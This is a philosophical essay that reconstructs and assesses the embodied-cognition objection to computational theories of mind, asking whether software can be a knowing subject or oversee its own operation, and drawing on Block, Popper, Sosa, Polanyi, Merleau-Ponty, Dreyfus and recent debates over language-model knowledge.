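# Whether Software Can Be a Knowing Subject: The Embodied-Cognition Objection to Computational Theories of Mind

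## The argument and the terms it uses

According to computational theories of mind, thinking is information processing, and a suitable program could carry it out. Defenders of the embodied-cognition objection reply that only a being with a body, acting in a situation, can know anything. If they are right, it seems to follow that software cannot understand or properly oversee its own operation.

Suppose that every night a program copies a clinic's records to a second computer. The records are strings of 0s and 1s. Before sending each string, the program adds a 0 or a 1, whichever makes the number of 1s even. A checking program on the second computer counts the 1s in every string that arrives and prints "all correct" if all the counts are even. After the message is printed but before anyone reads it, does anything in the building know that the copy is correct?

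The engineer who wrote the two programs is asleep and does not know how tonight's copy went. The checker did the counting, but if two digits in the same string flip, the count stays even and the checker reports "all correct" for a corrupted record. Defenders of the objection hold that a better checker would be no nearer to knowing anything, even if it compared every digit and could explain in good English what it had compared.

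### Computation, representation and function

The clinic's checker is close to a machine that the philosopher Ned Block uses as a first example in *What is functionalism?* (1996). The machine has two states, S1 and S2, starts in S1, and follows only two rules. If it receives a 1 while in S1, it prints "Odd" and moves to S2. If it receives a 1 while in S2, it prints "Even" and moves back to S1.

The machine performs a computation, which is a rule-governed transformation of states that carry information. The states also represent something, at least in a thin sense. Given the rules, the machine is in S2 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd, so an engineer can read S2 as "odd so far". A representation in the full sense is a state that is about something and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers disagree over whether computation requires representations of this kind. Michael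 Rescorla's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts Jerry Fodor, who thought that it does, with David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini, who think that a machine can compute with symbols that mean nothing. Something can also carry information without computing. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and so carries information about it, but few people would say that the thermostat computes.

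Computationalism is the view that mental processes such as reasoning, deciding and perceiving are literally computations, which neurons carry out in humans. This is a stronger claim than that the mind resembles a computer, but it does not require that anyone could program a mind as one programs a laptop. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes a cluster of computationalist positions. In the classical version, the mind works on symbols that combine like words in a sentence. In the connectionist version, the mind is a network of simple units, and learning changes the strength of the connections between them. Systems like ChatGPT are connectionist networks, so an objection to hand-written rules might not apply to them. The embodied-cognition objection is meant to apply to both versions. *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift* (Froese, 2007) points out that connectionists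 disagreed with the classical school about what sort of computation the mind performs, but neither side doubted that it performs one.

Functionalism is a different claim, about what makes a mental state the state it is. Block suggests that S1 can be defined only by its place in a pattern. It is whatever state outputs "Odd" when given a 1 and switches to a second state, which outputs "Even" when given a 1 and switches back. Gears and pulleys could implement these states, and so could transistors. Functionalists think mental states are defined in the same way. Janet Levin's *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an admittedly simplistic example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of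 nerve activity may play that role. If a silicon state plays it in an android, the android can be in pain too. Functionalists therefore think a mind could run on different materials, because their definition specifies a mental state's causes and effects but not what the state is made of.

Computational theories of mind don't imply that everything has a mind. Someone who shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice could afterwards pair the bucket's physical states with a counter's states, S1 and S2, and call the bucket a counter. Block answers that the bucket isn't a counter because it would not have responded correctly to other inputs, as a real counter would.

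The two views can come apart. Mendes Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, notes that many functionalists make no use of the comparison with software, and a computationalist of Fodor's kind need not define beliefs by their function. Put together, though, they yield the claim that the objection is aimed at. If thinking is computation, and if the pattern of a computation matters and its material does not, then the right program on silicon chips would think. (It doesn't follow that the clinic's checker knows anything. A computationalist can say that two states are far too few. The quarrel is over whether any program could.)

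### Four words for the body's part

Many opponents of this view use the label "4E cognition", which dates from academic meetings in 2006 and 2007. *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026) explains the four Es with the example of a blind person who finds their way with a white cane.

- Cognition is *embodied* if it depends on a body that perceives and acts, and not only on some hardware or other. If the arm that holds the cane became shorter, the person would have to learn to navigate again.
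- It is *embedded* if it depends causally on the surroundings, as when raised markings in a street help the person find a crossing.
- It is *extended* if something in the surroundings is part of the cognition and more than a help to it. On this view the cane belongs to the system that does the navigating.
- It is *enactive* if it consists partly in abilities to act. The person perceives by actively using the cane, and that use changes what the surroundings allow the person to do.

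Enactivism, the doctrine that developed around the last of these terms, makes a stronger claim than the term's definition. Enactivists hold that cognition arises from a being's activity in its surroundings rather than from processing inner models of them. Embodiment also has a weak form, in which the brain areas that control the leg take part in understanding the word "kick". This is still a claim about representations in the brain, so it should not worry anyone who holds a computational theory of mind.

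The only difference between "embedded" and "extended" is that the first is about causes of cognition and the second is about its parts, which philosophers call "constitutive". Lawrence Shapiro and Shannon Spaulding illustrate this with baking in the 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone.

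### Which claims about the body conflict with computationalism

In the current version of the encyclopedia entry *Embodied Cognition*, revised in November 2026, Dove (2021) writes that the research program "variously rejects or reformulates" the computational commitments of cognitive science. Whether researchers reject or reformulate these commitments depends on which of three theses they defend. The revised entry still calls these theses Conceptualization, Replacement and Constitution.

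Conceptualization is the thesis that the body limits the concepts a creature can acquire, so that creatures with different bodies would understand the world differently. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson trace the concept *up* to having a body that stands erect, and think that a spherical being would be unable to form some human concepts. Even if they are right, computationalism is a theory of how minds process contents, and a computationalist can accept that the body supplies those contents. Shapiro and Spaulding accordingly find Lakoff and Johnson's antagonism to computationalism unwarranted. Computationalism conflicts more narrowly with the view of some psychologists that a concept reactivates the sensory and motor activity of past encounters with the thing, since the symbols in classical models have no such tie to what they stand for. But even if those psychologists are right about people,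 software would probably just lack some human concepts or have odd ones of its own, which would not mean that it knew nothing.

Replacement directly contradicts computationalism. Its defenders want the science of mind to replace the concepts of symbol, representation and inference, often with the mathematics of systems that change continuously. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed James Watt's governor for steam engines as the model for cognition. When the engine speeds up, a spindle turns faster and the weights attached to it rise, closing the steam valve; the reverse happens when the engine slows. A programmer would have represented the current speed, compared it with the desired speed and calculated a correction. The governor keeps the speed steady without these steps, although some philosophers think it too contains representations.

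Computationalists reply that keeping an engine steady is very unlike thinking about unicorns, which we cannot interact with. They also reply, as Rescorla reports, that computational models can include sensory input and motor output, so attention to the body is no reason to give up on inner computation. If Replacement is right and human thought is not computation, the best reason for expecting a program to think is gone, but someone would still have to show that no program could come to know things in some other way.

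Constitution is the thesis that the body, and perhaps some of the world, are literally parts of the cognitive system. It often does not count against software, because some arguments for it rest on functionalism or computationalism. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue from functionalism. Their character Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps the address of a museum in a notebook. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what biological memory does for other people. Robert Wilson argues from computationalism that, since long multiplication is a computation, some of its steps can take place on paper. Both arguments work only because it makes no difference what carries out the step. Shapiro has drawn the awkward conclusion that they succeed to the extent that bodies, as bodies, do not matter to cognition. To use Constitution against software, an objector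 has to add that the body plays a part nothing else could play.

Replacement, then, is the only one of these theses that a computationalist must reject. Mendes Gonçalves goes further and argues that even the version of enactivism that begins from the biology of living things is compatible with modified forms of functionalism and computationalism. So the claim that the body matters to thought does not by itself show that software cannot know.

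### The argument in four premises

The following argument would close the gap. It uses two technical terms. A *knowing subject* is a being that has knowledge, as opposed to a thing that only stores or transmits information, as a library book does. A *purely computational supervisor* is a program that monitors, evaluates or corrects software, possibly itself, and has no body beyond the hardware that runs it.

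(1) To know is to be a subject that can tell what is relevant and can be right or wrong by standards that hold for it.

(2) Only a bodily, situated being is such a subject. (*Situated* means involved in particular circumstances that call for some actions and not others.)

(3) A purely computational supervisor has no such body.

So a purely computational supervisor is not a knowing subject.

(4) Overseeing an operation requires knowing it.

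So software cannot oversee its own operation.

This argument is a reconstruction. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, never set it out like this, and neither did the biologist Francisco Varela, who wrote *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Both argued mainly for premise (2), Dreyfus from the way skilled people respond to what a situation calls for and Varela from the way living things produce and maintain themselves. Premise (1) combines their concerns, since relevance was Dreyfus's theme and standards that belong to the subject itself were closer to Varela's. The step from not knowing to not being able to oversee is a further inference that needs its own defence, which neither of them supplied.

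The logic is in order. Anyone who grants the premises has to accept both conclusions, so a critic must find a premise to deny.

A mistake in Block's article illustrates what premise (1) means by standards that hold for a subject. The article also contains a version of the counting machine that accepts 0s. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the machine prints "Odd" if it is in S1 and "Even" if it is in S2. Block warns that this machine answers wrongly if its first input is a 0, but says that all its answers will be correct once a 1 has come in. In fact, it answers wrongly on every 0. If it receives a 1 and then a 0, for example, it prints "Even" after a single 1. The machine is still following its table, so its "Even" is an error only relative to what Block wanted the machine to do. Block's own error is different, because Block was trying to get the matter right and would presumably accept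 the correction. Defenders of premise (1) think that knowledge requires being open to this second kind of error.

The argument depends mainly on premise (2), which is stronger than much of what researchers on embodiment say. In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, Robert Wilson and Lucia Foglia take Varela, Thompson and Rosch to imply that only a creature with certain features, such as eyes, hands, legs and skills, can have certain *kinds* of cognitive capacity. One could accept that and still think that a bodiless program has other kinds. Froese doubts that philosophy alone can decide the matter, because theorists who assume that significance can be built from meaningless elements and those who assume that it comes first can each reject the other's starting premise. Froese looks to experiments to persuade either side.

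Premise (3) is nearly true by definition, but a critic can ask whether the hardware, or a robot's cameras and wheels, might count as a sufficient body. In a 2007 passage that Froese quotes, Dreyfus set a demanding standard, requiring "a model of a body very much like ours".

Watt's governor is a problem for premise (4). Opponents of computationalism chose it as an example because it regulates an engine without representing anything, and presumably it knows nothing either. So either regulating an engine is not overseeing it, or overseeing does not require knowing. A defender of the premise will likely reply that real oversight includes understanding why a state occurs and whether the standard for judging it fits, which neither the governor nor the clinic's checker can do.

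The word "own" adds nothing to the final conclusion. If the argument is sound, a program cannot oversee a different program either, and the clinic's checker fails for the same reason as a program that inspects itself. In this respect the argument differs from the better-known argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, whose defenders claim that human mathematical ability exceeds that of any Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer). Rescorla reports a wide consensus that the Gödel argument has no force against computationalism, but that consensus does not affect the argument from the body.

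The premises don't mention consciousness either. Block's well-known worry about functionalism is that a vast army of people could together carry out the functional organisation of a human mind, yet it is hard to believe that the army would feel pain or experience red. This worry is about experience, so someone could share it and still allow that the army, or a program, knows how many 1s have come in. The clinic can also assess how well its checker supervises, by finding out how many corrupted records it catches, without settling whether the checker knows or feels anything.

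## What it takes to be a knowing subject

Premise (1) requires a knower to be able to tell what is relevant and to be right or wrong by standards that hold for it. Several theories of knowledge require less, and under some of them a program could know things.

The word "know" also covers more than one achievement. A nurse who looks after a clinic's vaccine refrigerator knows *that* it should stay between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius and *how* to load the shelves so that cold air can move between the boxes. The nurse may also understand *why* the range has a lower limit (freezing ruins some vaccines). A new assistant could recite the range without being able to load the shelves, and could do both without understanding why the lower limit exists. Understanding helps when the instructions don't cover a situation, such as a delivery that has sat against the ice packs for an hour.

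Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how is separate from knowing that. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it is. If acting intelligently required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another rule, and so on without end. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. If Ryle is right and know-how is an ability, a program that translates well is a fair candidate for know-how even if it believes nothing, but on Stanley and Williamson's view it would have to know some facts.

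Either way, premise (1) has to cover knowing that something is the case. Showing only that programs lack bodily skill or deep understanding would not rule out their knowing that the refrigerator is at 5 degrees.

### Four accounts of the knower

Suppose a clinic's refrigerator was at 5 degrees at noon yesterday. The thermometer in its door showed 5, and a logbook in the clinic's library records the figure. A nurse who read the thermometer remembers the figure today. A program with access to the thermometer's records answers "5 degrees" when someone asks. Presumably the nurse knows what the temperature was. Do any of the others know it too?

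The traditional answer is that knowledge is justified true belief. In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) apply this test to language models, the programs behind systems like ChatGPT, which are trained to predict the next word of a text. They conclude that the models have neither beliefs nor justification, so crediting them with human-like knowledge is a category mistake. But they assume that belief is a mental state only humans and some animals have, which rules machines out from the start. A functionalist, for whom a belief is whatever state has the right causes and effects, would not make this assumption. Krzanowski and Lipińska themselves remark that another theory of knowledge, reliabilism, "opens the door" to knowledge in animals or machines.

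Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that dependably produces true beliefs. David Armstrong, in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), likened someone who knows something by sight to a good thermometer, whose reading matches the temperature because of a law of nature. On this view, neither the thermometer nor the logbook knows anything, because neither has beliefs. The nurse knows the figure, even if the nurse has forgotten where it came from. The program knows it too, if it has beliefs and its way of getting from records to answers rarely goes wrong. Reliabilists don't require a body, so a defender of premise (1) has to say either that programs have no beliefs or that a dependable link to the truth is not enough for knowledge.

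Keith Lehrer invented a character to show that it is not enough. Without telling Mr Truetemp, a surgeon implants a device in his head that measures the temperature and gives him a correct belief about it. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees. He is right, as he always is, but he has no idea why he thinks so and has never checked. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp does not know the temperature. If so, a knower needs some grasp of why its belief is likely to be true. (A stubborn reliabilist can insist that Truetemp does know, and some do.)

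Ernest Sosa's *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) handles such cases by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits *because of* the skill. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and Sosa calls an apt belief *animal knowledge*. *Reflective knowledge* also requires the believer to judge, competently, that the belief is apt. Truetemp has animal knowledge at most. The nurse also has reflective knowledge if they can correctly judge that the thermometer was working properly and that their memory for such figures is good.

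The thermometer and the logbook have no beliefs, so they have neither animal nor reflective knowledge. A program that merely looked up the figure would have animal knowledge at best. One that also tracked how far the thermometer had drifted, and withheld its answer when the drift was large, would be a candidate for reflective knowledge, and Sosa's definitions would not require it to have a body. The case for such a program is weakest when it is compared with the archer, who is trying to hit something, because it isn't obvious that the program is trying to do anything.

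Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that theories built around statements miss most of what a knower does. "We can know more than we can tell," Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People recognise one face among a thousand and can't say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, with the sharpness of the turn depending on their speed, and almost none of them could state the rule. Polanyi explained that a knower attends *from* some things *to* another. Someone who explores a cave with a stick relies on the pressure in their palm but attends to the rock the stick is touching.

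On this account the thermometer and the logbook know nothing, but like the stick they can help somebody know something, as when the nurse relies on the reading while attending to the vaccines. The nurse's memory of "5 degrees" is knowledge because it rests on much that the nurse never spells out, such as what the refrigerator is for and whether 5 degrees is a safe temperature. It is less clear whether the program knows anything. Polanyi's point is strong against hand-written rules, since programmers cannot write down rules that nobody can state. It does not apply to neural networks, which learn from examples. The developers of a network that recognises faces cannot state what it has learned either. But Polanyi's further claim in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), that knowing includes a personal commitment to the truth of what one knows, does apply to them. If programs cannot make that commitment,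 they can only help somebody else know something, as the stick does.

Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that the knowing subject is a bodily being at home in its surroundings, not something that uses a body as a tool. His example in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) is an organist who sits down at an unfamiliar instrument, with more keyboards than usual and the stops in different places, and is ready to perform after an hour's practice. Merleau-Ponty thought an hour was too short to build new reflexes, and he also denied that the organist memorises a plan of the stops. Instead, the organist settles into the instrument bodily, which Merleau-Ponty considered the basic form of knowing.

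*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes two of the ideas that go with this picture, both of which Dreyfus took up. In the *intentional arc*, a better grasp of a situation allows finer responses, which reveal more of the situation. *Maximal grip* is what people seek, usually without thinking about it, when they lean in to see a detail or tilt their head to locate a sound.

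The thermometer, the logbook and the program have none of this. The nurse is a harder case, because remembering a number at a desk takes no visible bodily skill. Merleau-Ponty could answer that the number means something to the nurse only because the nurse has spent a life among warm and cold things. That may well be true of nurses, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of knower. If the objection's defenders write Merleau-Ponty's account into premise (1), then premise (2), that only a bodily being is a knowing subject, follows at once, and they have assumed what they set out to prove. They need to describe the subject without mentioning the body, and then explain why only bodily beings fit that description.

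### Knowledge without a knower

The library fails on all four accounts. Karl Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, argued that the accounts are at fault. He distinguished three "worlds": physical things; states of mind, or perhaps dispositions to act; and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Someone who says "I know you are trying to provoke me" is reporting subjective knowledge, which belongs to the second world. An examiner who certifies that a thesis is "a contribution to knowledge" is talking about objective knowledge, which belongs to the third. Popper thought that scientific knowledge is entirely objective in this sense, and that philosophers who study believers in order to understand science are therefore studying the wrong thing.

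Popper begins his argument by imagining two disasters. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools and everything they have learned, including how to use the tools, but the libraries and the capacity to learn from them survive. After much suffering, civilisation could get going again. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and civilisation does not return for many millennia. Nobody knows any science after either disaster, so the books must account for the difference.

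Popper accepted that a book must be *capable* of being understood by someone to contain objective knowledge, but he held that it needs no actual reader, and not even a human author. When opponents object that a book is only paper with black spots until somebody understands it, his reply is that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left. Similarly, if a computer printed tables of logarithms to fifty decimal places and libraries stored them, each figure would be objective knowledge even if nobody ever looked at most of them.

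The contents of the third world also have properties that nobody put there. On Popper's view, people invented the sequence of whole numbers, but the primes and the difference between odd and even numbers came with it, and mathematicians had to discover them. Scientists work on a theory by trying to understand it, deriving it from another, looking for criticisms and proposing tests, and they can do all of this without believing the theory or claiming to know that it is true.

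Popper summed up the growth of knowledge in a formula:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

A problem (P₁) prompts a tentative theory (TT), criticism and testing eliminate errors (EE), and a new problem (P₂) emerges. If vaccines at a clinic keep losing their strength, someone may suggest that the refrigerator gets too warm. Staff check the log and find that the temperature never rose above 8 degrees, which rules out that theory and leaves the question of what else could be spoiling the vaccines.

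The two disasters prove less than Popper wanted. In the milder one, people can still learn from books, and the libraries would be useless if they could not, so the comparison shows that civilisation needs both books and readers. A critic can say that libraries contain only the means of acquiring knowledge. This did not bother Popper, who wrote that whether he was entitled to the name "objective knowledge" was "of no interest". But the name matters to premise (1). If Popper is entitled to it, the premise is false of knowledge in general and true, at most, of the subjective sort.

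On Popper's view, anything a program prints that someone could in principle understand and criticise belongs to the third world, just as a human author's work does. If a program finds a flaw in a theory, the flaw is real regardless of what found it. But this doesn't make the program a knower, any more than printing logarithm tables did. To be a knower, it would need subjective knowledge, which Popper described as "certain inborn dispositions to act" together with their acquired modifications. He applied this description broadly, attributing something like theories even to amoebas and plants. It is hard to apply to software, because a program can have dispositions to act but isn't born with them.

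*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) treats language models as similar to libraries. The models summarise, generalise and pass on what people have written, but nothing in their training serves the function of perception or theory formation, which aim at truth. This seems right for models that only imitate text, but it applies less well to a model whose developers reward it for answers that pass an independent check.

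### The dispute over "instrumental knowledge"

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, looked for a position between saying that language models know things in the ordinary sense and denying that they know anything. People ordinarily have what they call *worldly knowledge*. Someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball uses a *world model*, a mental representation that preserves causal structure, in this case how objects move under force. Language models have at least *instrumental knowledge*, which Yildirim and Paul define as knowledge of true propositions that a system has by virtue of its abilities. The main ability is inferring what task a text poses and predicting the next words accordingly.

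Yildirim and Paul tested how far the two can diverge by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 about the ball and the box ten times, and it answered correctly every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", GPT-4 answered eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere would be easier. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were as wording, which works for common phrases and fails for rarer ones. We can infer little from one 2023 model about what programs in general can do, but the result illustrates what knowing an answer without a world model might look like.

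Yildirim and Paul's best evidence that predicting words could produce a world model came from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the move lists of more than a million random games, without showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves. The researchers could also read the position of every disc from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to match. The network had therefore formed a model of the board and was using it. Yildirim and Paul were cautious about extending this result to ordinary language. Othello has only 64 squares and a few rules, and in a study of colour words, a language model's internal relations correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with those of human colour perception. They wrote that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that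 models trained on ordinary text recover the causal structure of the world.

In the version published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Yildirim and Paul (2024) change their definition of instrumental knowledge to "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". It is hard to deny that a capable model has some instrumental knowledge under the preprint's definition, which is close to Ryle's know-how. But the published definition requires someone to use the instrument, so it is fair to ask who that user is.

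In *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply in the same journal later in 2024, Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue that the only users are people. (Evan Thompson is a co-author of *The Embodied Mind*.) They point out that a map does not know the way home, and that nobody would call an abacus good at arithmetic. In their view, language models are tools too, and perform our tasks and none of their own. They also object to the term "instrumental", which psychologists already use for what animals learn about the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Such knowledge supports intervention, and they hold that no amount of prediction from observed data can yield the idea of *making* something happen.

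Yildirim and Paul admitted to one leap of faith, but Goddu and colleagues count three: supposing that a model of something could become the thing it models, supposing that finding statistical patterns could be a way to acquire causal knowledge, and treating language models as agents at all.

The claim about models is weaker than it looks. A simulated storm leaves everything dry, but a simulated calculator does give the sum. Computationalists and their critics disagree about whether knowing is more like raining or more like adding, so calling the leap absurd doesn't help settle the question. The claim about tasks has a similar gap, since a bookkeeper who adds up a client's accounts is doing someone else's task and still knows the total. Goddu and colleagues would presumably reply that the bookkeeper also has a life with purposes of their own, but then the argument depends entirely on having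 such purposes, and the map and the abacus are only illustrations.

Later writers have questioned the choice between tool and knower. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025), object when critics dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors without saying which critical capacity the models lack. This objection applies to the letter's examples of the map and the abacus, but not to the rest of the letter, which names agency and a grasp of causes as the missing capacities. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the category of an "agentic tool", which pursues goals that people set but does so with some independence. If such tools exist, being a tool does not rule out every kind of agency, and Goddu and colleagues would have to say which kind knowledge requires.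 Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes like this one to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which would explain why a result like the one from Othello changes so few people's minds.

### When the traffic light fails

Goddu and colleagues illustrate the gap between prediction and causal knowledge with coloured lights that appear on a wall in a repeating sequence of green, yellow and red. Someone who has watched for a while can predict that green will follow red without knowing that the lights come from a traffic light outside and would not appear without it. Rafiee and Sutton extend the example to cases where the traffic light breaks or someone has to stop the cars. They write that a system that has learned only the sequence "has nothing to fall back on", whereas an enactive system could intervene and explore.

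A predictor for a traffic light needs three rules: after green predict yellow, after yellow predict red, and after red predict green. It is never wrong as long as the light works. If the light sticks on red, the predictor keeps predicting green. A driver waiting at the junction has to notice that something is wrong, work out what could cause it, decide what to do based on the traffic rules and what the other drivers are doing, and then do it. The three rules help only with noticing the problem, and only if someone adds a fourth rule that compares each prediction with what the light did.

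The example shows that someone can predict a sequence perfectly and know nothing about its causes. Different mechanisms can also produce the same sequence, so watching the sequence alone may never reveal which of them is at work. But the example doesn't show that language models are in the predictor's position. People write about broken traffic lights, the police officer who waved the cars through and the engineer who found the fault, and a model learns from these reports of interventions as well as from regular sequences. Humans get much of their causal knowledge in the same way. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never run an experiment on it. Goddu and colleagues could answer that human readers bring to such reports an idea of causing that they first acquired by acting, and they cite evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire it from goal-directed actions,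 their own and other people's. That evidence is about how humans acquire the idea, and it doesn't settle whether the idea can be acquired in another way.

Acting does not guarantee causal understanding either. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a program that played a video game with a paddle, a ball and bricks. Although the program chose its own moves, it seems to have learned patterns of pixels specific to that game rather than anything about paddles and balls. A device can also respond correctly when a traffic light fails without understanding anything. In the United States, the cabinet beside a set of signals usually contains a monitor that switches all the lights to flashing if two conflicting directions show green at once. Its engineers foresaw that fault and built in the response. A fault that nobody foresaw would be a more informative test of whether a system has a model of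 what produces the lights. A body with eyes and hands would help the system acquire and check such a model, but the example gives no reason to think that a body is the only way to do so.

### Knowing and being conscious

A nurse in dreamless sleep still knows that the refrigerator should stay above 2 degrees. Knowledge of this kind is a standing condition that doesn't require any current experience. Some philosophers would add that a state counts as knowledge only if it could become conscious, as the nurse's could on waking, but that claim needs a separate argument.

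Reliabilists don't require a knower to be conscious. They ask where a belief came from, not what it is like to have it. Sosa's reflective knowledge requires a second judgement about the first, which sounds more like consciousness but still depends on what the believer judges and how competently. Polanyi speaks of awareness throughout, but one of the experiments he relied on suggests that knowing doesn't require it. Psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables they were. Polanyi counted this as tacit knowing. Popper held that subjective knowledge could be "a state of mind or of consciousness", but also merely a disposition to behave.

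Merleau-Ponty is the exception. His bodily subject perceives from the start, and the world is present to it in experience, so on his account nothing without experience could be a knower. Anyone who uses that account to object to software also takes on a theory of consciousness. Goddu and colleagues avoid this because they argue in their letter from agency and causes, not from what it feels like to know. Freire and colleagues likewise warn that crediting a system with competence or agency does not automatically credit it with experience. If a program turns out to know things, we will still have to ask whether it has experience.

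### The sense that the objection needs

For the objection to work, a knowing subject must be more than a reliable believer, because a program might be a reliable believer. The definition also cannot require a body, because that would make the argument circular. A definition that would work is roughly that a knowing subject is a being for which some things in its present situation matter more than others, and which is itself mistaken when it gets something wrong, as Block was about the counting machine.

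A being can go wrong by two different standards. A bacterium that swims towards a poison goes wrong by the standard of its own survival, while a mathematician who miscounts the primes below a thousand goes wrong by the standard of truth, even if nothing in the mathematician's life depends on the count. Survival gives the body an obvious role, since living bodies are what can die, but it is the wrong standard for arithmetic, where a harmless error is still an error. If the standard is truth, it is unclear why a body should be necessary. A program that withdraws its answer when someone produces a counterexample at least behaves as if that standard applied to it. A defender of premise (1) therefore has to argue that only a being that already has needs can be held to the standard of truth. Varela and later enactivists supply such an argument.

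Even if that argument works, insisting on the demanding sense has drawbacks. A program could have reliable information, have know-how in Ryle's sense, and add to knowledge in Popper's sense, yet still not count as knowing. Those three things are most of what people want to find out about when they ask whether a program knows something. Truetemp would also lack knowledge, and so might a dog that remembers where its bowl is, if answering to the truth includes accepting correction.

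The definition of "knowing" matters most for premise (4), that overseeing an operation requires knowing it. The premise is plausible in the reliabilist's sense, because a supervisor with no dependable link to the facts is useless. It is much less plausible that a supervisor must also have something at stake. The clinic wants its corrupted records found, and it is not obvious why finding them should require a being that can be harmed.

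## Dreyfus on relevance, skill and the body

The first case for premise (2), that only a bodily, situated being can be a knowing subject, comes from Hubert Dreyfus. People constantly pick out the few things that matter in a situation, and they rarely notice that they are doing it. Dreyfus argued that they can do this because they have bodies with skills and needs, and that a digital computer could not.

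Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that when Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s, his students told him that the computer had made his theories of knowledge obsolete. The RAND Corporation then hired him to evaluate its AI work. Most AI researchers were working on symbolic AI, in which programs store facts as strings of symbols and apply fixed rules to them. Brey lists three assumptions that Dreyfus found behind these programs: that human thought consists of manipulating symbols by formal rules, that all knowledge can be put into rules that hold regardless of context, and that the world is made up of separate, determinate facts. Dreyfus wanted an account of intelligent behaviour that needed none of these assumptions, and he built it on Merleau-Ponty's idea of the bodily subject.

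### What a body contributes

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus describes someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake. The first sip tastes of neither water nor milk, and the drinker, briefly unable to identify it, wants to spit it out. Once the drinker thinks of milk, its other qualities become recognisable, including whether it is fresh or sour. The drinker can make out the features only after guessing what the whole thing is. If people recognised drinks by checking off features, they would have to make out the features first. The drinker guesses milk rather than petrol because this is a meal, where milk is likely.

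From cases like this one Dreyfus derives three contributions of the body that he found in no computer program.

- *Partly indeterminate anticipation.* People expect something without expecting any item on a list of alternatives. Someone who looks at the front of a house takes it to have a back, but no back in particular.
- *Anticipation of a whole that gives the details their meaning.* A haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh.
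- *Transfer between senses and limbs.* A person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, with a foot or by looking at it. A computer, he thought, would need a list of visible traits, a list of tactile traits and a way of comparing them.

It isn't obvious that the first two need a body, since a disembodied mind could presumably have vague expectations too. Dreyfus answers that these anticipations are a readiness to act. A listener catches a rhythm by being ready to move with it. A person has to move their hand over a cloth in a certain way to feel that it is silk, and someone without the skill feels only a confused sensation. Seeing takes similar skills, such as focusing and finding the right distance.

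Dreyfus illustrates such skills with the blind man's cane, which plays the same part as Polanyi's stick. The man attends to the things the cane touches and not to the cane itself. He gets its tip to the kerb without working out where either of them is. The engineers building robot arms at MIT had to calculate the positions of the arm and the block, and then bring the two together.

Dreyfus imagines how someone could acquire such a skill without doing the calculations. A person waves a hand at random and happens to touch something, which satisfies a need to cope with things. The person can then repeat the movement, this time in order to touch something, and the only principle involved is "Do that again." A physicist could describe the movement with equations, but the person did not use them to produce it.

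This is a neat suggestion, but it leaves open what "that" refers to. If the hand starts from a different place, the same muscle contractions will miss the object. The person has to repeat what *mattered* about the movement, so the question of relevance comes back at the level of the muscles. Dreyfus could reply that the body keeps adjusting until it has a good grip on the situation, and never has to represent which feature counts. But reinforcement learning programs can do something similar. They try out actions, often at random at first, and become more likely to repeat those that were followed by a reward. This is close to "Do that again", except that a programmer supplies the reward, while the person already has the need.

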